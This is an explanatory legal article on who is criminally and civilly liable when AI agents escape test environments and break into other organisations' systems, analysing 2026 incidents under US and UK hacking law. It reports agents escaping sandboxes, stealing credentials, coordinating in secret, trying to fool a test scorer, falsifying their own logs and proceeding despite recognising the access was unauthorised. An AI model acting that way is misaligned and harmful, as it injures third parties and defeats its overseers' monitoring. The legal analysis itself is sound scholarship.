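# Legal responsibility for crimes committed by AI agents that spread across the internet

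## What have AI agents done, and what must the law decide?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or user accounts. A chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, but an agent chooses its own next step. If asked to find a fault in a program, for example, it can keep working, sometimes for days, using the result of each step to choose the next without a person's approval. Between July and September 2026, four of the largest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed that their models had got out onto the internet during tests and entered other organisations' computers. In most countries, a person who did that on purpose would be committing a crime. When an agent does it, lawyers are unsure whether anyone has committed a crime and who has to pay for the damage.

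The word "agent" can mislead, because in law it means a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal. Software is not a person in that sense, so the rules on agency do not automatically apply to it.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the AI model an agent runs on. The operator (called the "deployer" in some laws) is the company or person that starts the agent and controls its access to other systems. The user gives the agent its task. An outside tester is a firm that builds or runs trials for a developer, usually in a test environment (or "sandbox"), a computer system that should be closed off from the rest of the world. A host is whoever owns or rents a machine that the agent runs on or works through, very often without knowing the agent is there. The victim is whoever suffers the harm.

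One company can fill several of these roles. In the July incident, OpenAI was developer, operator and user, since it trained the models, ran the test and set the tasks. But in ordinary commercial use, one company trains the model, a second builds a product on it, and an employee of a third types the request. Each of them controls and knows different things, and much of the legal argument depends on these differences.

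### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The break-in there is the best documented of the 2026 incidents, because Hugging Face, an outside team and the company that ran the agents have all published accounts.

The incident began during security trials that OpenAI resumed on 7 July. They included ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Some of the usual safeguards were off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 traces the agents' actions from 8 July, when they reached the public internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 login credentials of Hugging Face users and passed them to the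 others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research (both organisations study the risks of AI systems) spent six days examining the records at OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security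 incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. A later reconstruction by the company, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and its disclosure gives no figure for the loss.

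No person told the agents to go there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also quotes the reasoning text of an agent considering the attack on Hugging Face: "This is arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern across the transcripts, where agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

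The accounts differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI's first statement said they were looking for the answers to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators interpreted the intrusion the same way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already work out the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that nobody could have solved. The disagreement probably matters less to a court than to an engineer, because in both versions the agents entered a stranger's computers to get a score in a test that OpenAI had set.

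What OpenAI knew, and when, matters much more. In late May, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and the trials restarted two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within the week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look harder at its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the break-in, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on 21 July.

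Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios was relying on OpenAI's report, so the two accounts interpret the same evidence differently. The METR team cannot settle the matter because OpenAI set the period under review, nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the inquiry did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate. To find out what the company understood in May and June, a court would have to obtain the internal records itself.

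It would also have to treat the agents' logs with some care. In about 7% of the transcripts that the METR team examined, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases the team found were small experiments, but it could not rule out larger ones.

The agents also used other people's accounts and software on the way. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. They also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and worked from there. Modal says its own platform stayed intact. The holders of those accounts were hosts, in the sense given above, and arguably victims too.

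### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. Six of these runs, the earliest in April, ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, and had instructed it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside tester whose environment Anthropic was using, had misunderstood each other.

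Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which gave the model access to a security firm's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached only two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

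All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models. That is also the more comfortable description for a company that sells the models, but the open connection does support it. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR. On 10 September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access.

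Much less is public about the remaining two incidents, although the companies involved have admitted both. Meta has said that a "misconfiguration" during testing let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google has made a similar disclosure. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report of 24 September, gives each incident about a sentence.

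The only source here for the case of the Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, is a lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four American advocacy groups drew up in November 2026 against five AI companies, alleges in one clause that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It cites a BBC News report of 23 September that names an OpenAI agent. The complaint also alleges a false report to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and the bypassing of a paywall around vote-count data from the State of Georgia, citing press reports that tie both to Anthropic's models. If the Philadelphia allegation is true, the offences go beyond hacking.

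The attribution involving RubyGems, a public repository of software written in the Ruby language, has the weakest support. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the allegation appears in the complaint California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November. No court has tested it. The "RubyGem" mentioned in OpenAI's technical report was a package that agents used against a server inside OpenAI, so it isn't evidence about the public repository.

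Nobody has a reliable total of incidents involving AI agents. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK rightly adds that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September, put the number of security incidents under investigation at the leading companies in the tens of thousands. That figure presumably includes many events that no prosecutor would look at.

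### Three kinds of case

Headlines about "rogue AI" run together situations that the law treats very differently.

Sometimes a person uses an agent to commit a crime, for example by telling it to break into a bank. The agent is then a tool, and existing legal ideas are enough to reach the person who gave the order. Hugging Face at first thought it was dealing with such a case. Its disclosure of 16 July referred to an "attacker" and left open whether he was using a commercial model that he had tricked out of its safeguards or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run it). The company reported the matter to law enforcement on that basis. Five days later, OpenAI's statement changed the legal character of the event, although the 17,000 recorded actions were the same. Investigators who have only the victim's logs may be unable to tell whether a person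 ordered the crime.

In the second kind, an agent does something criminal while pursuing a lawful task. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents both belong here, but a court would notice a difference between them. Anthropic's models were told to attack and were falsely assured that everything within reach was part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents were given targets inside the test but left it, while producing text recognising that the outside world was out of bounds. In Anthropic's case, the human error was plainly the failure to check the connection. In OpenAI's case, it was in how the company trained the models, built the test environment and handled the alerts.

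The third kind is an agent that acts with no one in control, either because its operator can no longer stop it or because it no longer has an operator. The clearest example would be self-replication, where an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer and the copy keeps running after the company has shut down the original. None of the incidents above clearly went that far. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test. OpenAI spent more than a week unaware of what its agents were doing, but it could have ended the runs at any time, and it did so once it understood the problem. The law has ways of blaming a company for failing to watch an agent, which is different from being unable to stop it.

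The boundary is not entirely clear. On 19 July, agents that ran on a different OpenAI model and had no part in the original break-in found access keys that the earlier agents had left in the company's systems. They used the keys to regain administrator rights, so the earlier run still had effects after it ended. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

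### The legal concepts

The same break-in can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the court can fine the defendant or, if the defendant is human, imprison them. The prosecution must meet a high standard of proof, which in English-speaking countries is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the victim usually sues for money to cover the loss, and has to show only that the claim is more likely right than wrong. Public authorities can also bring civil cases, as California has done. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says legal experts are more hopeful about civil claims than about prosecutions, partly because the burden of proof is lower.

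A crime normally has two parts: a prohibited act, such as entering a computer system without permission, and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), the mental state that the particular offence requires. The same defendant usually has to supply both, and this rule is hard to apply when an agent commits the act. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the employee would have supplied both the act and the intention. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in The Straits Times that OpenAI would also have been liable for the employee's wrong. This is vicarious liability, in which one party, typically an employer, is liable for a wrong that another commits. Weil says the law treats the same act by an agent very differently, "at least for now". Matthew Tokson, who teaches law at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find a guilty mind in anything that is not human, even though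 the agents' reasoning text may look like evidence of one. If he is right, courts would have to look for the guilty mind in the people around the agent.

Mental states form a ladder, from the hardest to prove to the easiest. The lowest rung needs no mental state at all.

| Rung | Meaning | For a company whose agent broke in |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person wants the result | It wanted the agent to enter the victim's system |
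| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | It was as good as certain that the agent would break in somewhere, and ran it |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes an unjustified risk of harm | It saw a real risk of a break-in, had no good reason to take it, and ran the agent |
| Negligence | The person fails to take reasonable care, whether or not he noticed the risk | A careful company would have checked the connection or followed up the alert |
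| Strict liability | Fault is irrelevant | The agent caused the loss, and that is enough |

Most serious crimes require a mental state from the upper rungs of the ladder above. Civil claims between strangers usually rest on negligence, and strict liability is an exception for particular activities and products. Lawyers do not always use these terms in the same way, so experts can seem to agree or disagree more than they do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company would have to be "at least reckless" for a prosecution to succeed, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead. On the ladder above, that is knowledge rather than recklessness. The difference could decide a case. An alert about agents roaming inside a research network might show that a company was aware of a risk, but it comes nowhere near showing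 that the company was certain they would break into Hugging Face.

Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that an AI agent is like a tiger whose owner has put no lock on the cage. The owner is at fault because he knew what a tiger could do and left the cage unlocked, so Nelson's argument is about recklessness or negligence. Under strict liability, the owner would be liable even if he had fitted an excellent lock, and common-law courts do treat keepers of dangerous wild animals that way. Tokson reports that some people who think about AI agents want strict liability for any company whose agent breaks out, while others want a court to ask whether the company could have foreseen and prevented the escape.

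Incidents become easier to foresee once similar ones have happened. OpenAI could tell a court that nothing of the kind had happened before. Calo thinks later defendants will lose that argument, since showing that a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same conduct might therefore carry a different level of fault in September 2026 than in April.

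An offence may also require a level of fault that nobody had. This creates a responsibility gap, meaning a harm or criminal act for which no person meets the legal conditions of responsibility. Someone may still be liable in civil law, which requires a lower level of fault.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company in California tests an AI agent. The agent leaves the test environment and uses a rented server in Germany to enter the database of a health supplier in Australia. The supplier loses A$400,000. Two working copies of the agent remain on strangers' machines. Nobody at the company told the agent to do any of this.

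A prosecutor would need an offence, a defendant and a state of mind, and might find that the agent did the act but no human had the required state of mind. The supplier wants its A$400,000 back and could try to recover it from the California company, from an outside tester if there was one, or from whoever rents the server in Germany, who may be another victim.

The two copies make the case harder. While the agent was running in its test, this was a case of the second kind, a crime committed in the course of a lawful task. Once the company can no longer reach the copies, they fall under the third kind, and they may do more damage months later from the computers of people who have never heard of the company. The agent also started in one country, passed through another and did its harm in a third, and those people's computers could be in a fourth.

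## Does an AI agent's break-in make its company guilty of hacking?

An AI agent's break-in probably does not make its company guilty of hacking under American federal law as of autumn 2026, unless someone at the company meant the agent to enter other people's computers. Some lawyers think that one provision of the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, reaches an AI company that was only reckless, but even that provision requires an intentional break-in. The courts have not settled the matter. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms told clients in August 2026 that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

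### Four offences

The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, applies to "whoever" commits any of the offences it lists. Four of them could plausibly cover an agent's break-in. All four concern a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Computers outside the United States also count if their use affects American commerce or communication, so nearly every computer on the internet qualifies.

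| Offence | Act | Mental state, and what it attaches to | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2)(C) | Entering a protected computer without permission, or going beyond the permission given, and obtaining information | Intention, as to the access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knowledge, as to the sending; intention, as to the damage | 1 year, or 10 if serious harm follows (more for injury or death) |
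| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Entering a protected computer without permission and damaging it | Intention, as to the access; recklessness, as to the damage | 1 year, or 5 if serious harm follows |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Entering a protected computer without permission, causing damage and loss | Intention, as to the access; none, as to the damage and loss | 1 year |

Taking information is an aggravated offence if the defendant did it for commercial advantage or private gain, did it to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. For the damage offences, serious harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, interference with medical care, and damage to ten or more protected computers.

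"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" is broader because it includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigating and responding to the break-in. Almost any intrusion therefore causes loss, but an intruder who only reads and copies files may cause no damage. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though a prosecutor could argue that the agents impaired the integrity of its systems by taking full control of a machine. A charge of taking information fits the facts more easily, because the agents copied private code.

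Of the four offences, only intentional damage does not depend on access. It fits a person who tells an agent to release destructive software. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published resembles the act this offence covers, but nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted to damage a stranger's computer.

### What the recklessness is about

The case for charging the laboratories rests mainly on the reckless-damage offence. A legal note on the July incidents, published by Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles, argues that this offence includes a recklessness standard, and that a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it runs a highly capable model, gives it the task of exploiting software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former chief of the cyber section at the US attorney's office in Los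 Angeles, similarly told Tucker he thinks the Justice Department has statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

Both may be right about the testing. OpenAI restarted its trials two days after finding that agents had taken control of one of its own servers, and a jury might well call that reckless. But in the statute, recklessness applies to the damage, while the access must be intentional. The offender is someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A man who hacks into a hospital to read a celebrity's records, aware that he may crash the server, commits this offence if the server crashes. A company that only risked its agent breaking in hasn't, on the ordinary reading of those words, intentionally accessed anything. The damage-and-loss offence requires no fault as to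 the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

The Act's history supports the same conclusion. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state for taking information from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate Judiciary Committee said it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and focus on people who showed a clear intent to enter. The committee didn't list recklessness, so a prosecutor could argue that Congress never addressed it, but that would be a weak basis for a criminal charge because the statute itself requires intention.

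The note on Mondaq relies on two court decisions, both involving deliberate access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the cars. The other decision, *United States v. Morris*, is a closer comparison to an AI agent's break-in.

The same lawyers suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the Act allows civil suits only against someone who has violated it, so the victim has to prove the same intentional access. It also bars suits under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a company would describe a badly built test environment in roughly those terms.

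### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm, a program that travels from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was. The worm could enter a computer by exploiting a fault in a mail program or in a program that gave out information about the computer's users, by using a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, or by guessing passwords.

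Morris did not want the worm to crash anything, so he designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. A programmer could defeat that check by making a computer falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

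Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost sites from $200 to more than $53,000 each.

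A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage and a loss of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government should have had to prove that he meant to shut people out of their computers.

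The judges disagreed. They found the punctuation inconclusive and compared the provision with the 1984 version it had replaced. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in 1984, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" before the access only. The court concluded that intent to gain access was enough, even if Morris had not intended any damage. Today's damage-and-loss offence has the same structure.

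Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to send mail across the network. The court rejected this argument too, because he had exploited holes in programs rather than using them as intended, and had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account.

Lawyers cite this case against AI companies because Morris was convicted even though his worm did harm he never wanted, on machines he had not individually chosen. But Morris wrote the worm to enter strangers' computers and released it on purpose. He misjudged how many copies it would make. OpenAI had put a barrier, however inadequate, between its agents and the internet, and no published account suggests that anyone there wanted the agents to cross it. A closer parallel to Morris would be a company that sends out an agent with instructions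 to spread and later finds that it has spread too fast.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Its staff intended an intrusion, but the company says they meant it only for a fictional target inside a closed system. That looks very similar to the "mistaken" or "careless" access that the Senate committee wanted to leave out.

### Acting without permission, and knowing it

To be guilty of hacking, an intruder must also lack authorization. This would be easy to show in the Hugging Face case, because nobody had given the agents permission to be there. The difficult cases mostly involve people who use a valid password in a way the owner dislikes.

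In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database for his work, and the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the CFAA. *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, in the National Law Review, explains that the Court treated access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. Under the ruling, a person who may enter that part of the system doesn't commit hacking by misusing what is there.

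*Van Buren* narrowed the Act, and the Justice Department revised its instructions to prosecutors the following year, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* (2022). The narrower reading would not help an agent that uses a stranger's credentials. Law professor Orin Kerr proposes a test for shared passwords in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). Under his test, someone who borrows a password has the account holder's permission only while acting on the account holder's behalf. The test treats anyone who uses the password for their own ends like someone who stole it. The OpenAI agents were not acting for the Hugging Face users whose credentials they had found, so Kerr's test would treat the credentials as stolen.

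The knowledge requirement is a bigger obstacle. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, last updated in May 2022, prosecutors do not charge a defendant with access without authorization unless he knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can prove this from technical barriers he met, warnings he received, or his own statements and behaviour.

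There is plenty of evidence of that sort for the July break-in, including the agent's text that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But this evidence comes from the agents, and the policy concerns what a defendant knew. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. Unless internal records show that somebody knew earlier, prosecutors would have no person who knew the facts during the break-in.

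This awareness requirement is, strictly speaking, the Department's guidance to its own lawyers, although *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) presents it as part of the law. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general could change it. Changing it would probably not make a conviction much easier, however, because it reflects what the Department thinks it must prove to show that someone acted knowingly or intentionally.

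AI companies might also point to the part of the policy that tells prosecutors to drop cases of good-faith security research, but the definition is narrow. The person must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that class of machine or service safer. OpenAI was measuring its own models' abilities and had not planned to involve Hugging Face's servers. Some of the policy's other factors favour prosecution, such as the need to deter a new area of crime or a novel technique.

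By late September, federal officials had been inconsistent about whom they would pursue. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to give priority to enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order can change the Justice Department's priorities but not the elements of the offence, and its wording best fits a person who uses an agent as a tool. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche has promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. When Tucker reported these remarks on 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

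### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on AI agents and the CFAA concerns a shopping assistant. There was no precedent on the question, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can browse and buy on Amazon through a customer's account when the customer tells it to. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued in November 2025.

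On 9 March 2026 a federal district judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case went on. The judge considered the customers' consent irrelevant because Amazon had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had set a precedent for this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), holding that a website's owner can withdraw a company's permission even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

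At the appeal hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The panel decided the case without answering his question. On 4 August it set aside the order, reasoning that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

This conclusion depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, whereas the defendant's systems in *Power Ventures* sent messages directly to Facebook's platform. The panel therefore treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon.

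The Ninth Circuit panel did not think the Assistant could be the person the statute refers to. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel as calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law, which defines access more broadly, was likely to fail for the same reason.

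Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges on 18 August, Yona (2026) reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is preliminary because the panel judged only how likely Amazon was to win. The panel expressly left open tort claims and questions about other kinds of agent.

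The ruling offers AI laboratories little reassurance. If an agent is a tool, somebody must be using it, and a laboratory's own test has no customer who could be that user. Cooley lists two facts that might have changed the outcome: more control by the company over its agent, and direct communication between the company's servers and the website. In July, OpenAI set the tasks and ran the agents itself, although some of them worked through other people's accounts along the way. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had accessed nothing, but it could still argue that any access was unintentional, since the ruling does not address intent.

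The ruling may be less favourable to users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added his comments to McCarthy's post, asks what users' legal position is if Perplexity is not liable. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent guesses an airline employee's password to see unpublished fares. On the panel's reasoning, the customer may be the person who accessed the airline's system. His defence would then be the same as the laboratory's, that he never intended the break-in.

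### Does it matter that it keeps happening?

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey isn't sure an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say any of the companies was trying to break in. Ryan Calo's test, which requires a company to have been substantially certain the crime would occur, would probably also rule out charges over the July break-in, at least on the published facts.

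Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney at Rimon Law, thinks this defence will soon stop working. He told Johnson that only the very first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, any further one is at least "knowing".

This argument has some merit. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs had ended in unauthorised access. A company that repeated all those runs under the same conditions, including the faulty connection, should expect about six more. It would not know which computers its agents would enter, but neither did Morris. In legal terms, its mental state would be close to knowledge that a break-in would happen somewhere.

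But a company would presumably change the conditions. Once it has closed the connection and added monitoring, the old escape rate is a poor guide to the new one, and knowing that agents can escape is different from being practically certain that one will. Kajunju's argument also shows only knowledge, while the law requires intentional access. For taking information, Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally". A prosecutor could make the respectable but untested argument that Congress meant this change to protect people who stumble into a file by accident, not a company that is sure its next test will end in a break-in.

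Repeated incidents would probably help the prosecution most where a company had clear warning and changed nothing. On this point, the case against OpenAI is stronger for later incidents than for the first. Before the first, its staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but no one had publicly reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. By 20 September, when California's complaint alleges the escape occurred, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed accounts of what their agents could do.

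Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the case for prosecution at a Senate hearing around the end of September. He suggested that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm is right that an employee who had done what the agents did would be in serious trouble, and so would the employer. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf and within the scope of the job. But its guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a 2009 appeals court ruling against Philip Morris, quoted in an earlier Mondaq article. When Ohm replaces "AI agent" with "employee", he adds the one element the prosecution lacks, a human employee with a guilty mind. If he had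 replaced it with "software", the same reports would read like the history of a defective product.

The substitution is therefore a good argument that the law should treat the two cases alike, because the victim is in the same position in both. But it doesn't accurately describe the CFAA in 2026, especially now that an appeals court has called an AI agent a tool.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* treats unauthorised access separately from causing harm. Under section 1, the basic hacking offence, the defendant must cause a computer to perform some function, intend by this to obtain access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage, or even that the defendant gained access.

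Section 3 covers interference. The defendant must do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised. He must also intend to impair, or be reckless about impairing, the operation of a computer or program, the reliability of data, or people's access to programs or data. The intention or recklessness need not relate to any particular computer, program or data. Parliament made this explicit, whereas an American prosecutor would have to infer it from *Morris*.

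Unlike the American reckless-damage offence, section 3 does not require the prosecution to show intentional access, so it seems to suit a runaway agent better. The Act also treats a person who causes an act to be done as doing it, and a company that starts an agent causes a great many acts. But under section 3, as under the American offence, it is enough to be reckless about the harm, not about permission. Starting a test on the company's own servers is an authorised act. If the prosecutor relies instead on the commands the agent sent later, he has to find someone at the company who knew of them and knew they were unauthorised.

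### The invented example

In the invented case of the Australian health supplier, the database that the agent entered would count as a protected computer if its use affects American commerce or communication. The supplier's A$400,000 loss is far above the $5,000 threshold, provided it consists of losses the Act recognises, such as the cost of the response and revenue lost while systems were down. The agent had no permission to enter the database. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent was a tool, and the company that ran it is the most likely party to have "accessed" the database.

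These facts still don't make the company guilty of a crime, because nobody there intended the agent to enter the supplier's system. The offenses of taking information, causing reckless damage, and causing damage and loss all require that intention. The offense of intentional damage fails because nobody wanted to harm the database. The two copies left on strangers' machines may have impaired those machines, which could add victims but wouldn't change what anyone at the company intended.

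Small changes to the story would change the answer. If an employee released the agent deliberately to prove a point about bad security, as Morris did with his worm, the employee could be guilty even if he hoped it would do no harm. Suppose instead that the supplier had never hired the company, but staff mistyped an address and aimed an authorised security test at the supplier's computer. They would have meant the agent to enter that computer but believed they had permission, and under the Justice Department's policy prosecutors would not charge them.

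The case is harder if an engineer notices at noon that the agent is inside the supplier's database and leaves it running until the evening to see how far it gets. From noon onwards, he knows the facts and may want the access to continue. If the database then crashes, his recklessness about the damage becomes relevant.

If the supplier were in Manchester, British prosecutors would have the link with the United Kingdom that they need. On the original facts, charges under sections 1 and 3 would both fail, because nobody at the company knew of any unauthorised access or act. The engineer does know from noon onwards, but in either country his lawyer would argue that he only watched, and that both laws punish people for doing something. That defence would be much weaker if he had typed even one instruction telling the agent to carry on.

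## Who is criminally responsible when nobody intended the crime?

Under present law, often nobody is criminally responsible if the crime requires intention or knowledge, as fraud and hacking do. Where negligence is enough, prosecutors can usually find a defendant, but it may be the employee who worked most directly with the machine rather than the company that built it. Most of the reforms lawyers have proposed would make companies easier to convict, but it is hard to do that without also punishing people who did nothing wrong.

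### "Make me lots of money"

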